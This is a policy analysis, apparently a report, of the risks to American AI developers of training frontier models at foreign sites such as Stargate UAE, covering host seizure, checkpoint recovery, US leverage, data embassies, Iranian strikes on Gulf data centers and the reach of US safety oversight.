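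A developer could try to hold its site through a subsidiary in a country that does have an investment treaty with the UAE. Many investors seem to do this, since most of the investment covered by the UAE's treaties falls under its agreements with Switzerland, Belgium–Luxembourg and Mauritius, which are all financial centers. But arbitration is far too slow to save a run. The UAE's 2020 model treaty requires the parties to spend three months trying to settle before a case can begin, which is nearly the length of a 100-day run.

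### A run that stops on day 60

Suppose a developer starts a 100-day run abroad and the host stops it on day 60. The developer has a fresh checkpoint at home, so the model survives. The remaining 40 days of work take 80 days on a home site half as large, and the model is ready on day 140 instead of day 100. For other cases,

finish day = day of the stop + wait for a free site + (100 − day of the last surviving checkpoint) ÷ relative size of the new site

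The table assumes that a site with suitable chips is free at once.

| Last checkpoint outside the host country | Size of the new site | Finish day | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 60 | Same size | 100 | None |
| Day 60 | Half as large | 140 | 40 days |
| Day 53 | Half as large | 154 | 54 days |
| Day 60 | One-fifth as large | 260 | 160 days |
| None | Same size | 160 | 60 days |
| None | Half as large | 260 | 160 days |

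Resuming from a checkpoint that is a day or two old loses only that much training, so encrypted drives sent by courier are good enough. Without a checkpoint at home, the developer has to repeat all 60 days. But even a recent checkpoint doesn't help much without a large enough site to resume the run. A developer with a fresh checkpoint and a site one-fifth the size of the original finishes no sooner than one that has to start over at a site half the original size.

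The wait for a site could be the largest term in the formula. A developer's chips at home are normally busy with inference and research, and freeing them means disappointing customers or stopping other projects. If the developer has to build a new site, the delay could approach two years, and by then the unfinished model would hardly be worth completing.

The chips may be lost too. If the site held 200,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each, they would have cost $6 billion, much more than the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to develop a leading model. The chips' owner, which might be Oracle or G42 rather than OpenAI, would bear that loss. A developer that rents could therefore lose less money than its landlord or cloud provider, but more time.

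In the worst case, the host keeps a working copy. With the day-60 checkpoint and the whole cluster, it could finish the model on day 100, while the developer would need until day 140. With only a quarter of the cluster, the remaining training would take the host 160 days. In either case, the host would need the decryption keys, the training code, the data and people able to run everything without the developer's help. Even if it never resumed the run, it would hold an unfinished model that might already be very capable.

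### What the United States could do in return

If American operators administer the cluster, their fastest response would be to use software to shut it down and erase its memory before anyone locks them out. Washington could also order them to do so. Richardson and colleagues found that American companies operated 18 percent of 775 data center projects outside the United States, but 48 percent by investment value. Among projects reported to involve AI, the American share was 56 percent by value. The data ends in 2024, before the UAE campus, and investment value is only a rough measure of compute. The finding matters because export controls mainly restrict shipments, while an order to an American operator covers chips already in place.

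They also warn that a legal claim doesn't guarantee control. Oracle's headquarters would receive the American order, but its technicians in Abu Dhabi might face an Emirati order to leave the machines on, with police there to enforce it.

Licensing changes are the next fastest measure. When BIS moved the UAE into a more favored country group in July 2026, it relied on a legal exemption from advance notice, public comment and any delay before the rule took effect, according to the Federal Register. It could presumably reverse the move just as quickly. Saudi Arabia is even more exposed. June Park, a political economist, notes in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026) that Washington can revoke the Saudi license for a specific product or user. Switching suppliers wouldn't help either country much, because AMD's and Qualcomm's chips need the same American approvals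 as Nvidia's.

A cutoff of new chips and spare parts would hurt a host that had stolen a run, but not soon enough to stop it from finishing the run. At the failure rate that Wang cites for large clusters, 200,000 chips would suffer 2,000 to 4,600 critical failures a week. If one failure in ten required a new chip, a host with no replacements would lose only about 1 percent of the cluster in 40 days. Over several years the cutoff would do much more harm, since competitors would move to newer chips while the host's aged.

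The president could also retaliate by freezing Emirati assets in the United States under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Jimmy Carter froze about $12 billion of Iranian assets in 1979, and the settlement that released them set up a tribunal that awarded American claimants more than $2 billion. The UAE has invested about a trillion dollars in the United States, some of it in computing capacity. G42's cloud company Core42 is expanding a site in New York to 60 megawatts and has leased 20 megawatts in Minneapolis. The Abu Dhabi fund MGX also has stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, so stopping one of their runs would damage an Emirati investment even before Washington reacted. A freeze would also harm the United States, because every other foreign investor would see it.

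The UAE depends on the United States most for defense. Since the war began in February 2026, Iran has targeted the UAE more than any other Gulf Arab monarchy, and the US administration has notified Congress of about $8.6 billion in possible arms sales to the country. The Congressional Research Service concludes that no other single power could match American military help. The two countries' 15-year defense cooperation agreement, in force since 2019, is not a mutual defense treaty, so the United States could reduce its support without breaking a formal promise to defend the UAE.

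### Who would lose more from a break?

The UAE would lose more in a complete break. It would lose access to new chips and American cloud software, its assets would be at risk, and it might have to face Iran with less American help. The United States would lose one data center campus out of many, access to Al Dhafra, a base its forces use, and perhaps a supply of high-purity aluminum. The UAE supplies almost 90 percent of the high-purity aluminum that American manufacturers use for certain defense equipment, according to a Semafor figure cited by the Congressional Research Service. These losses are serious, but the United States could probably replace them over time.

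Recent events mostly support this. In August 2026 the UAE suspended all trade with Iran, reportedly at Washington's request, although the UAE had been supplying about a third of Iran's imports. But Abu Dhabi doesn't always do what Washington wants. In 2021 it withdrew from a purchase of up to 50 F-35 fighters and 18 drones after the Biden administration paused the sale, partly over the UAE's ties to China. Iran wasn't attacking the UAE when Abu Dhabi gave up the prized F-35s.

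A developer can't count on Washington to use all its leverage, however. The United States would be unlikely to freeze a trillion dollars or withhold missile defenses because a data center had lost power for a week, especially while it needed Emirati help against Iran. American leverage is therefore a good deterrent to seizure but a poor one to delays, inspections or a quiet request for access. These milder steps are also the easiest for a host to deny or explain.

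The host government gains bargaining power as the site is built. The economist Raymond Vernon described this pattern in the 1970s as the "obsolescing bargain". A foreign company has the advantage before it invests, because it can go elsewhere, and loses it once it has spent its money on something it can't move. OpenAI may still be in the first stage. The Congressional Research Service reports that it had not signed a lease at the campus as of September 2026, but the report seems to confuse Stargate UAE with an Amazon facility that Iran damaged, so the detail about the lease needs some caution. If it is right, now is the time for OpenAI to demand terms on power, access and backups.

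AI chips weaken Vernon's pattern in one respect, because a cluster falls behind within a few years, whereas a copper mine produces for decades. The host therefore needs the foreign companies' goodwill again with every new generation of chips. It has also sunk its own money into buildings and power plants that would be worth much less without American tenants. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM that there is "a genuine lock-in effect" between American cloud companies and the Gulf.

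Over a single run, though, goodwill in three years' time may not matter much. The host has the most leverage around the middle of the run, when the developer has already spent a lot and can't yet use the result. The less capacity the developer has at home, the more leverage the host has. In the example above, a developer with an equal site in Texas can refuse almost any demand, while one with a site a fifth as large faces a delay of more than five months. To be safe from pressure, a developer should therefore keep enough capacity at home to resume its largest foreign run, which removes part of the reason for going abroad.

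### Is the Gulf another Taiwan?

Brookings compares training clusters abroad to Taiwan's chip factories, since both are slow to replace, and calls the comparison "useful, if imperfect". It warns that the United States might therefore have to promise more military protection to countries that host such clusters.

A data center is much easier to replace than Taiwan's chip factories. Taiwan makes the great majority of the world's most advanced chips, with equipment and skills that took decades to assemble. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and started volume production there in late 2024, with less advanced technology than it was using in Taiwan. A large American data center takes less than two years to build and can use the same chips as a site in Abu Dhabi. The UAE would also need far more than one campus to matter to the whole industry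 as Taiwan does.

The analogy with Taiwan is even weaker on host leverage, because Taiwan hasn't used its factories to coerce Washington. The usual fear is that China will attack or blockade the island, so the comparison is about danger from a third country and the burden of defending a distant place. Oil concessions are a closer match for pressure by the host itself. Brookings is right about the timescale of one run, since nobody can replace either a chip factory or a gigawatt cluster in 100 days.

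### Are treaty allies safer hosts?

On paper, Gulf monarchies protect property about as well as American allies do, but the two groups differ in who can make the government honor those protections.

| Host | Written protection of property | Who can restrain the government | Defense tie to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Constitution promises just compensation | Courts whose top judges the leadership appoints | Major Defense Partner, no mutual defense treaty |
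| Saudi Arabia | Basic Law promises fair compensation | Judges whom the king appoints | Major Non-NATO Ally, no mutual defense treaty |
| United Kingdom | European Convention on Human Rights | Independent courts, though Parliament can override them | NATO |
| Norway | Constitution promises full compensation | Independent courts and parliament | NATO |
| Canada | Ordinary law, with no property clause in the Charter of Rights | Independent courts and parliament | NATO |
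| Japan | Constitution promises just compensation | Independent courts and parliament | Security treaty of 1960 |

No treaty now lets American investors take any of these six governments to arbitration, so courts and politics matter more than usual. In the four allied countries, a developer could seek an urgent court order against the government with some hope of getting one, and could also go to the press and the opposition. Emirati and Saudi rulers face much less legal and political resistance, which is also why they can approve sites so quickly.

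Allies sometimes quarrel with American companies and with the US government. In 2008 the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador took timber rights, water rights and power plants from AbitibiBowater, a paper company incorporated in Delaware, after the company announced that it would close a mill. Canada paid C$130 million to settle the company's claim under NAFTA, which gave American investors a right to arbitration that they have since lost. In March 2025, during a tariff dispute, Ontario put a 25 percent surcharge on electricity exports to three American states and suspended it a day later. Norway announced the same year that it would temporarily ban new cryptocurrency mines to save power. A developer in any of these places could face large unexpected costs.

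Gulf disputes tend to be more sudden and more personal. In August 2018 Saudi Arabia expelled Canada's ambassador, froze new trade and investment, and recalled thousands of students because Canada's foreign ministry had called for the release of jailed activists. In 2017 the UAE and its neighbors cut ties with Qatar and closed their airspace to its planes. Qatar Airways later brought a foreign-investor arbitration against the UAE, according to the OECD. In a similar dispute with Washington, a Gulf government could suddenly use a training run as leverage. Sudan is already a source of tension between the UAE and the United States. UN monitors have implicated the UAE in backing a militia there that the State Department accuses of genocide. The UAE denies it, but some members of Congress want to restrict arms exports until the support stops.

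A host might also interfere with a run because Washington had threatened it first. Since 2025 the United States has imposed tariffs on all four of these allies, and none has responded by threatening an American data center, which is some evidence that their restraint holds under pressure.

The European Union also has power over the model itself. Under its AI Act of 2024, the European Commission can demand information about a general-purpose model, test it, and ask for access to it, including its source code. The Commission can also restrict the model, have it withdrawn from the European market, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue. It has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 training operations, which can be before the run ends.

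None of this is a strong reason to avoid training in Europe. The AI Act applies to any developer that offers its model in the EU, whether it trained the model in France or in Texas, and it mostly does not cover research before release. The United Kingdom, Canada and Japan are outside the EU, while Norway adopts much of the EU's market law. Training in France would also subject the run to French courts, police and grid operators, but France would have those powers as the host even without the AI Act.

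### Could a data embassy bind the host?

Gulf governments' answer to fears about jurisdiction is the data embassy. The law firm Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* defines this as a data center that stands in one country but falls under another's law and control. Estonia and Luxembourg signed the first such agreement in 2017. Estonia keeps copies of core government databases in a Luxembourg data center that local officials can't enter without Estonia's approval. G42 has been offering foreign governments a similar service in the UAE, according to Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026).

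Saudi Arabia has gone furthest with the legal details. It published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025 but had not enacted it by January 2026. The draft describes three kinds of site, which Bird & Bird's *KSA* (2025), a note by another law firm, sets out:

- A private hub, which a foreign government runs itself with immunities like those of an embassy.
- An extended hub, which an approved operator runs for a foreign government.
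- A virtual hub, which a local provider runs for private customers, with each customer's data under the law of its home country.

An American developer isn't a government, so it would need the US government's help to use either of the first two kinds of hub. The virtual hub suits a developer better but gives weaker protection. American courts could order the disclosure or preservation of the developer's data, and Saudi authorities would help enforce final orders. But Saudi authorities could still intervene if they thought the Kingdom's vital interests were at stake. A private hub would get more protection, including a Saudi promise to safeguard its connections and resources. Officials could enter it only in an emergency, such as a fire or a national crisis.

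A dispute serious enough to threaten a run might well count as a national crisis or a matter of vital interest, and the Saudi government would decide whether it did. The Council of Ministers could also end the arrangement to protect national security or if diplomatic relations are broken off. In an extended hub, operators outside the boundary stay under Saudi law unless they have an exemption, according to the law firm Al Tamimi & Company (2025). The state would presumably therefore keep its control over the electricity supply.

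The United States might gain more from data embassies than developers would. According to a Bloomberg report cited by EnterpriseAM, the law could let the United States control computing power in Saudi data embassies and keep Chinese users from accessing it. That control would still depend on Saudi consent. Jesse Marks, who runs a consultancy on the region, told EnterpriseAM that it is "a big ask" to put sensitive computing on another country's territory without letting that country see it.

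Governments usually keep such a promise to real embassies, but not always. The Vienna Convention protects an embassy's premises even after diplomatic relations end or a war begins. Iran nonetheless let militants hold the American embassy from 1979 and ignored an International Court of Justice order to release the hostages. Most governments respect embassies because they have embassies of their own to protect. Data embassies are not yet reciprocal in this way. Yasir Atalan, a researcher at CSIS, thinks that moving government data abroad will depend on reciprocity. The UAE could create some by keeping important state data in the United States under the same terms.

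A narrower promise might protect a training run better. The Saudi draft gives guest countries 120 days to retrieve their data, according to EnterpriseAM. If a host also agreed to keep the power on and stay out of the building for 120 days after ending an agreement, any 100-day run already under way could finish. The host could break that promise too, but only openly, and American leverage is best at deterring open breaches.

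## How exposed is a foreign site to war?

Even a host government that never interferes with a run can't stop another country from attacking the site. In March 2026 Iran hit commercial data centers in the Gulf, and six months later their owner gave up on recovering some of the data. Stargate UAE is near an air base that Iran has also targeted.

### The strikes of March 2026

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. On March 1, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the UAE, and another exploded near an AWS facility in Bahrain.

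AWS divides each cloud region into availability zones, which are separate data centers with their own power, cooling and networks. It designs a region to survive the loss of one zone. The strikes knocked out two of the UAE region's three zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Several large Emirati banks and the ride-hailing company Careem reported disruptions.

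The damage extended beyond the points of impact. Firefighters at the first UAE site shut off the mains power and the generators, and AWS then had to wait for permission to turn the power back on, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon data centre in UAE confirms fire incident, services impacted*. Backup generators therefore can't keep a site running during a fire if firefighters shut off all power. AWS also reported structural damage, and water damage from putting out the fires.

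AWS first expected to reconnect that zone within several hours. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that by March 3 it was warning customers of a "prolonged" recovery. A second zone in Bahrain failed in April, taking the whole region offline. On September 15, AWS said it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one particular UAE zone, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). It was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

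Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had targeted the Bahrain facility because AWS hosted US military work there. AWS declined to comment. An Air Force contractor said classified government work stays in facilities inside the United States, though some contractors' data may have been affected. Iran could attack a site even if it were wrong about the work done there, and it could easily make the same claim about OpenAI, which has worked for the Pentagon.

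### Iran's threats against Stargate UAE

On April 3 an Iranian newspaper published a video in which Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE if the United States attacked the country's energy infrastructure, according to the Slovenian article *To je nova tarča Irana* (2026). Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari promised "complete and utter annihilation" of energy and technology facilities with American ties, according to Republic World's *'Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google'*. The video included a map of the site, whose location was not public.

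Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, according to The Straits Times. The base hosts American troops. Its air defenses may partly cover the campus, but a missile that misses the base, or debris from an intercepted one, could land on the data center.

Iran repeated the threat on November 30. Mohsen Rezaei, the head of its Supreme National Security Council, told CNN that Iran could cause the "greatest economic crisis of the century" by hitting data centers that American companies are building in the region. Stephen N R (2026) notes in *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare* that Rezaei offered no evidence that attacks would do that much damage, and that Gulf states have shown they can intercept them. The United States is also likely to have about half of the world's data center market by 2030. Rezaei was almost certainly exaggerating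 the economic effect, but disabling a single site would take far fewer successful attacks.

The war was not clearly over when he spoke. The two sides agreed to a 14-point ceasefire in June, but it soon broke down, and American forces have kept striking Iranian targets periodically, according to IBTimes UK's *'Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century'*.

### The plan to break up the campus

The UAE originally planned the 5-gigawatt project as one campus of about 26 square kilometers. In September, four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that it would now probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials were considering putting some of them underground. Facilities with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, might go inside mountains in the north and northeast. Reuters could not determine how close the new plan was to final or how it would affect costs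 and timing.

G42 replied that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that its details were "subject to continuous review". That doesn't contradict Reuters, whose sources expected the first phase to go ahead with some added protection against air attack. Stargate UAE is that first phase, so dispersing the rest of the project would still leave OpenAI's cluster at the site shown on Iran's map.

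OpenAI may still have time to ask for a safer site. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* cites a September Wall Street Journal report that the company had not signed a lease.

### Why a training cluster is hard to protect

An attacker could stop every chip in a building without damaging any of them. Brookings points out that losing cooling systems, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline. Almost all the electricity a cluster uses turns into heat, so a 200-megawatt site has to remove about 200 megawatts of heat continuously, and the equipment that does this needs open air. The transformers usually stand outside too, and a replacement for a large one can take two years or more to arrive.

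Some of the weak points are off-site. Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the UAE government's head of cybersecurity, argued in November that protection has to extend to "the substations, cable routes and subsea links", according to Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026).

Partial damage disrupts a training run more than it disrupts serving users, because the chips in a run work in lockstep. An operator that serves users from ten equal buildings and loses one still has about nine-tenths of its capacity. A training run spread over the same ten buildings stops completely until engineers can restart it on the other nine.

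### What dispersal would cost a run

Dispersed sites need extra grid connections, backup power and cooling, and splitting a cluster can reduce training performance, as Zanon notes in The National. The loss of performance may be small within a country the size of the UAE. Suppose two sites have to exchange one two-byte number for each of a trillion weights after every training step, and that the exchange may take two seconds. The connection then has to carry

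16 trillion bits ÷ 2 seconds = 8 terabits a second

A training run could be split between Abu Dhabi and the mountains of Fujairah, with a pair of modern optical fibers carrying the data between them. The sites would be only about 200 kilometers apart, so distance would add about a millisecond each way. Epoch AI found that developers could split a run over much longer distances. The bigger drawbacks are duplicate equipment, more places to defend and cables that an attacker could cut.

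Dispersal also makes interruptions more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that a single campus has a 10 percent chance of being disabled during a run, while each of five smaller sites has a 5 percent chance. If the run uses all five and the risks are independent, the chance that something stops it is

1 − 0.95⁵ = 23 percent

Each hit would remove only a fifth of the chips, though, so engineers could resume training on the rest. The developer would accept more frequent interruptions in exchange for a much smaller chance of losing everything. But in a war, the risks to the sites aren't independent. AWS had already dispersed its UAE region over three zones, and Iran knocked out two of them at about the same time.

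Dispersing a training run across sites also conflicts with the SL5 draft's ban on direct network connections between weight enclaves, so a developer in the UAE could have trouble protecting the run from both missiles and spies.

### Concrete, jamming and interceptors

Most ordinary security spending does not protect a site against air attack. Security consultants cited by EnterpriseAM estimated that fences, gatehouses and vehicle barriers cost $5 million to $20 million, and said advanced security can account for up to 5 percent of construction costs. Reuters's sources described more ambitious measures for the UAE.

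| Measure | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Blast-resistant concrete | Protect the server halls | Cooling equipment and transformers remain exposed |
| Backup power and cooling | Keep the site running after some kinds of damage | Firefighters may have to shut off the backup too |
| Electronic jamming | Confuse drones that rely on radio or satellite signals | Does little against weapons that navigate without them |
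| Drone and missile interceptors | Destroy weapons before they arrive | A large attack can exhaust the supply |
| Underground halls | Protect the chips from most strikes | Power and heat still have to pass through the surface |

Cheap drones are hard to defend against because the defense has to succeed almost every time. If it stops each drone with 95 percent probability, its chance of stopping all n drones in an attack is 0.95ⁿ, which is 36 percent for 20 drones and 8 percent for 50. One drone getting through may not disable a well-built site, but the attacker can try again the next night. An Iranian long-range drone costs perhaps $20,000 to $50,000, while a Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million. Guns and small interceptor drones are much cheaper than Patriots, so defense isn't hopeless. Brookings still doubts that hardening would reliably protect a site from sustained swarms or from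 attacks on its power supply.

Soliman told EnterpriseAM that Ukraine has shown how to build computing infrastructure under constant attack. Ukraine has kept its digital services running, but it did so partly by moving government data to cloud servers abroad. Its experience supports keeping backups more than it supports putting a large cluster within range of attack.

### Backups, sabotage at home and the Emirati alliance

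AWS's experience supports the reply that copies stored elsewhere limit the loss. According to Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, most of its customers got their systems running in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach. The customers who permanently lost data had stored it only in the places that were hit. A developer should therefore keep copies of its checkpoints in another region, not just in another building.

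But a frontier run would be harder to move to another region than a bank's systems, because it needs a whole cluster rather than a small part of the region's capacity. Justin Copie, who runs a company that works with AWS, told Haranas that people don't realize how scarce computing capacity is. The original site probably wouldn't recover in time either, since a run may last only 100 days and AWS was still replacing damaged infrastructure more than six months after the strikes.

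American sites can be physically attacked too. In 2013 gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California. In 2021 a Texas man pleaded guilty to plotting to blow up an AWS data center in Virginia, after an undercover FBI employee had given him fake explosives. Hostility to data centers has grown since then. TechSpot's *After Iran threatens to attack US data centers abroad* (2026) reports that some Americans responded to Rezaei's threat by suggesting that Iran hit their local facilities instead, though that isn't evidence of a plot. A saboteur with a rifle could interrupt a training run in Texas, but he couldn't keep attacking for weeks with missiles and drones, as Iran can in the Gulf.

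The UAE fought beside the United States in the war, and BIS cited its support when easing chip exports in July 2026. Its part in the war makes the Emirati government less likely to turn on an American developer, but it also gives Iran another reason to attack the UAE.

### Would Washington have to defend the site?

The published terms for the UAE campus include no American promise to defend it. But the new security commitments that Brookings warns about could arise anyway, because a president might find it hard not to respond if Iran destroyed billions of dollars' worth of American chips and perhaps killed American staff.

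The United States has been drawn into protecting commercial assets in the Gulf before. In 1987 it put Kuwaiti oil tankers under the American flag and began escorting them, and by April 1988 the US Navy was sinking Iranian warships. The US response was more restrained in 2019, after a drone and missile attack cut Saudi oil output by about half. The United States blamed Iran and sent troops and air defenses but did not bomb Iran.

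A data center campus would probably get a response closer to the one in 2019, at least while it holds a small part of American compute. The United States already has to protect its troops at Al Dhafra, so defending a nearby site would add less to its burden than defending one in a country with no American base. The burden would grow if developers came to depend on the campus for their largest runs, or if the UAE spread it across many sites that each needed air defenses, because interceptors used there wouldn't be available for bases or cities.

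American clusters in the Gulf could also make Washington more reluctant to fight. Stephen N R reads Rezaei's threat as an attempt to worsen the economic and political consequences of renewed American strikes. If a developer's best unfinished model were in Abu Dhabi, Iran could threaten something that matters to the United States without attacking American territory. The more valuable the site, the better the threat would work, whether or not Washington had promised to defend it.

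Hosting a cluster in Norway or Japan would change much less, because treaties already commit the United States to help defend both countries. Neither is free of danger, since Norway borders Russia and Japan is within range of Chinese and North Korean missiles.

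## Does compute abroad weaken US control even if nothing is stolen?

Some critics would object to a large American cluster in the Gulf even if nobody stole a model, interfered with a run or fired a missile. They expect advanced AI, which depends on compute, to determine how much economic and military power a country has. A government has legal power over the chips on its soil, so every large cluster abroad would give the host some power that the United States would otherwise have, whoever uses the chips.

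Supporters of the Gulf deals mostly agree that AI will matter a great deal. But they don't think a data center's location determines who controls it, since the operator, the chips and the software can all be American.

### How much compute is where

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate where AI chips have ended up since 2022, while the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, counts advanced clusters. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* and *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimate who owns the chips, regardless of location.

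| What the estimate measures | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Location of AI compute since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 72% | About 10%, including Chinese-made chips |
| Location of advanced clusters, May 2025 (Carnegie Endowment) | Almost three-quarters | Not given |
| Ownership of AI compute, end of 2025 (Epoch AI, Epoch AI) | 71% for five American companies alone | Just over 5%, without smuggled chips |

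None of these estimates has a separate figure for the Gulf, which is part of the 18 percent that is in neither the United States nor China. Its share is probably much smaller than that. The world's AI chips needed a little over 10 gigawatts in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The 200 megawatts planned for Stargate UAE by the end of 2026 are less than 2 percent of that.

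If a finished 5-gigawatt campus had been added to the world's AI compute in January 2026, it would have made up about a third of the total, measured by power. If the rest of the world has reached 50 gigawatts by the time the campus is finished, the campus will have about 9 percent.

National shares of compute are also a poor guide to frontier training, which depends on the largest single clusters. A country with 5 percent of the world's compute could still host the largest cluster. In May 2025 an unnamed administration official said the G42 deal could put the world's most powerful training facility in the UAE by 2029, according to Just Security. That looks less likely now that the UAE is considering breaking up the campus.

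### Do chips for the UAE deepen a shortage at home?

When BIS eased its export rules for the UAE in July 2026, Chris McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote that the change would worsen the "already extreme supply shortage for AI chips in the US" and slow American construction (Eastland and King, *US eases export curbs on UAE, opening door for AI chip sales*).

Chips and their parts seem to be scarce. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes the semiconductor supply chain as increasingly strained. Paul Bloch, whose company DDN sells data storage to G42, said in Semafor's *UAE AI development faces bottlenecks, executives say* that the cost of building large data centers had more than doubled in five months. When factories are at full capacity, sending chips to Abu Dhabi means other buyers have to wait for theirs.

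The effect is fairly small at the quantities reported so far. If the reported quota of 500,000 chips a year were filled entirely with GB300s, each worth about 2.5 H100s, it would come to 1.25 million H100 equivalents. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that two million Huawei chips would equal about 4 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2026. If a Huawei chip is worth half an H100, which is Epoch AI's estimate for the company's best one, Nvidia's output that year is about 25 million H100 equivalents, and the quota would take about 5 percent of it. This calculation is crude because it combines two separate estimates, so the true figure could easily be half or double that.

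Four-fifths of the quota was meant for American companies, so they wouldn't lose all of those chips. OpenAI would have the same number of chips to train on, but fewer of them would be in the United States. G42's fifth is a clearer loss, though some of its chips might otherwise have gone to buyers in Europe or Asia.

McGuire's claim also depends on whether chips or power limit American construction. If finished chips in the United States are waiting for electricity, sending some abroad takes little usable compute away from the country. If chips are the limit, a foreign site moves compute abroad without adding to the world's total. People who defend Gulf sites by pointing to America's slow grid therefore assume that power is the tighter limit, while McGuire assumes that chips are. Both can be right about different developers or different years. The UAE may not be able to plug in its chips quickly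 either, since Bloch also counted suitable buildings, power and expertise among its bottlenecks.

The claim may become stronger. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* predicts that the top developers could take a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years, which would make their growth depend more directly on how many chips factories make. The July rule also set no cap on sales to approved buyers, so the quota may no longer limit anything.

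Just Security raised a political version of the same worry, that American companies have less reason to press for faster permits and more power at home if they can build in the Gulf. It suggested that Washington could make later shipments to the Gulf conditional on equal progress in building at home. The published terms contain no such condition, although the UAE's matching investments partly serve the same purpose.

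### Aschenbrenner's case against Gulf clusters

AI safety researchers argued against Gulf clusters before the UAE campus existed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's team for controlling very capable AI, made the best-known early case in his essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He thought AI able to do the work of human researchers was plausible by 2027. If so, the clusters companies were then planning might train and run it, and there might not be time to reverse a decision about where to build them.

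In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner feared that a Gulf dictatorship could steal the weights, or seize the data center and run the AI itself once the race became intense. He thought the threat alone would give such a government influence over the most important technology in the world, and compared this to America's dependence on Middle Eastern oil in the 1970s. He wanted the clusters in the United States or close democratic allies, so his argument doesn't rule out Norway or Japan.

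Aschenbrenner also denied that the United States lacked the electricity. He argued that American natural gas could supply even very large clusters, and that the real obstacles were climate commitments and slow permits. Similarly, a reader commenting on *America Makes AI Chip Diffusion Deal with UAE and KSA*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, a forum popular with safety researchers, pointed out that the campus needs 5 gigawatts, while the United States generates about 440 on average. The country therefore has enough energy overall, but a developer may still be unable to get a gigawatt to a particular site by next year.

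The strength of this argument depends on how soon very capable AI arrives. A cluster's location matters a great deal if such AI could arrive during the cluster's lifetime, but if it is a decade away, the United States has time to notice a bad arrangement and build elsewhere.

The argument also applies to inference. Once a model can do valuable work by itself, the number of copies a country can run depends on its inference chips. A host country that seized a big inference site and the weights stored there would gain a large artificial workforce, even if no one had trained a model within its borders. So if Aschenbrenner's reasoning is right, very large Gulf sites of any kind are a concern.

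Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took a similar position in a staff memo that Wired published in July 2025. He opposed large training clusters in the Middle East because he thought authoritarian governments could use them for military dominance or leverage over democracies, but he was willing to accept Gulf investment in Anthropic. The Abu Dhabi fund MGX co-led the company's $30 billion funding round in February 2026, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). The distinction is defensible, since a shareholder with less than 5 percent can't switch off a cluster. However, a company that needs Gulf money may find it harder to criticize Gulf projects.

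*Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East*, by Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, revived the comparison with oil, arguing that the United States should not enter a new dependence on the region just after escaping its dependence on the region's oil. The comparison is imperfect because nobody can choose where oil deposits are, while the United States already has most of the world's compute and can build more.

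A different response is to help the host develop its own safety oversight. Another reader in the LessWrong discussion had spent a few days encouraging the UAE to set up an AI security institute, a public body that tests advanced models, but didn't plan to continue. Such an institute could make accidents less likely, but it wouldn't address concerns about the host government's power.

### How far US safety oversight would reach

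Safety researchers also care about location because they want someone outside the company to be able to find out that a run has become dangerous and stop it. Most American tools for doing this work through the developer, so they still apply when it trains abroad. For example, California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. It defines these developers by how much compute they train with, regardless of where the chips are.

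| Measure | How it reaches a run abroad | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | The developer has to file them | A foreign landlord's staff have no such duty |
| Audits | The developer can hand over records from anywhere | Inspectors need the host's consent to compare the records with the machines |
| Outside evaluators | They can test the model remotely or use a copy in the United States | If the site is isolated from outside networks, they need visas and permission to enter |
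| An ordered halt | The developer or an American operator can stop the run by software | US officials can't enter the building or cut its power |

The gap in audits is probably the most important one in ordinary times. An auditor who has only the developer's records can't tell whether they leave out some of the chips. To check, someone has to count machines and read power meters. Before the first chips were licensed, Chavez expected export licenses for the UAE to require logs, audits and US inspection rights (*U.S. AI Statecraft*, 2025). Approved buyers no longer need those licenses, so it is unclear whether the rights survive.

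Chavez also found that Stargate UAE had no formal oversight agreement like the one between Microsoft and G42. Under that agreement, a joint committee is supposed to meet every quarter, and Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London. This would be a slow way to supervise a training run, because the committee might meet only once in 100 days. The agreement also appears to cover only systems that Microsoft operates.

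No US statute plainly lets officials order a developer to stop training, even inside the United States, so they would have to adapt an emergency or export-control power. If they found a power that applied, an American developer would have strong reasons to obey an order to halt a run abroad, since its executives, bank accounts and most of its staff are in the United States. The order could still fail if the host government countermanded it.

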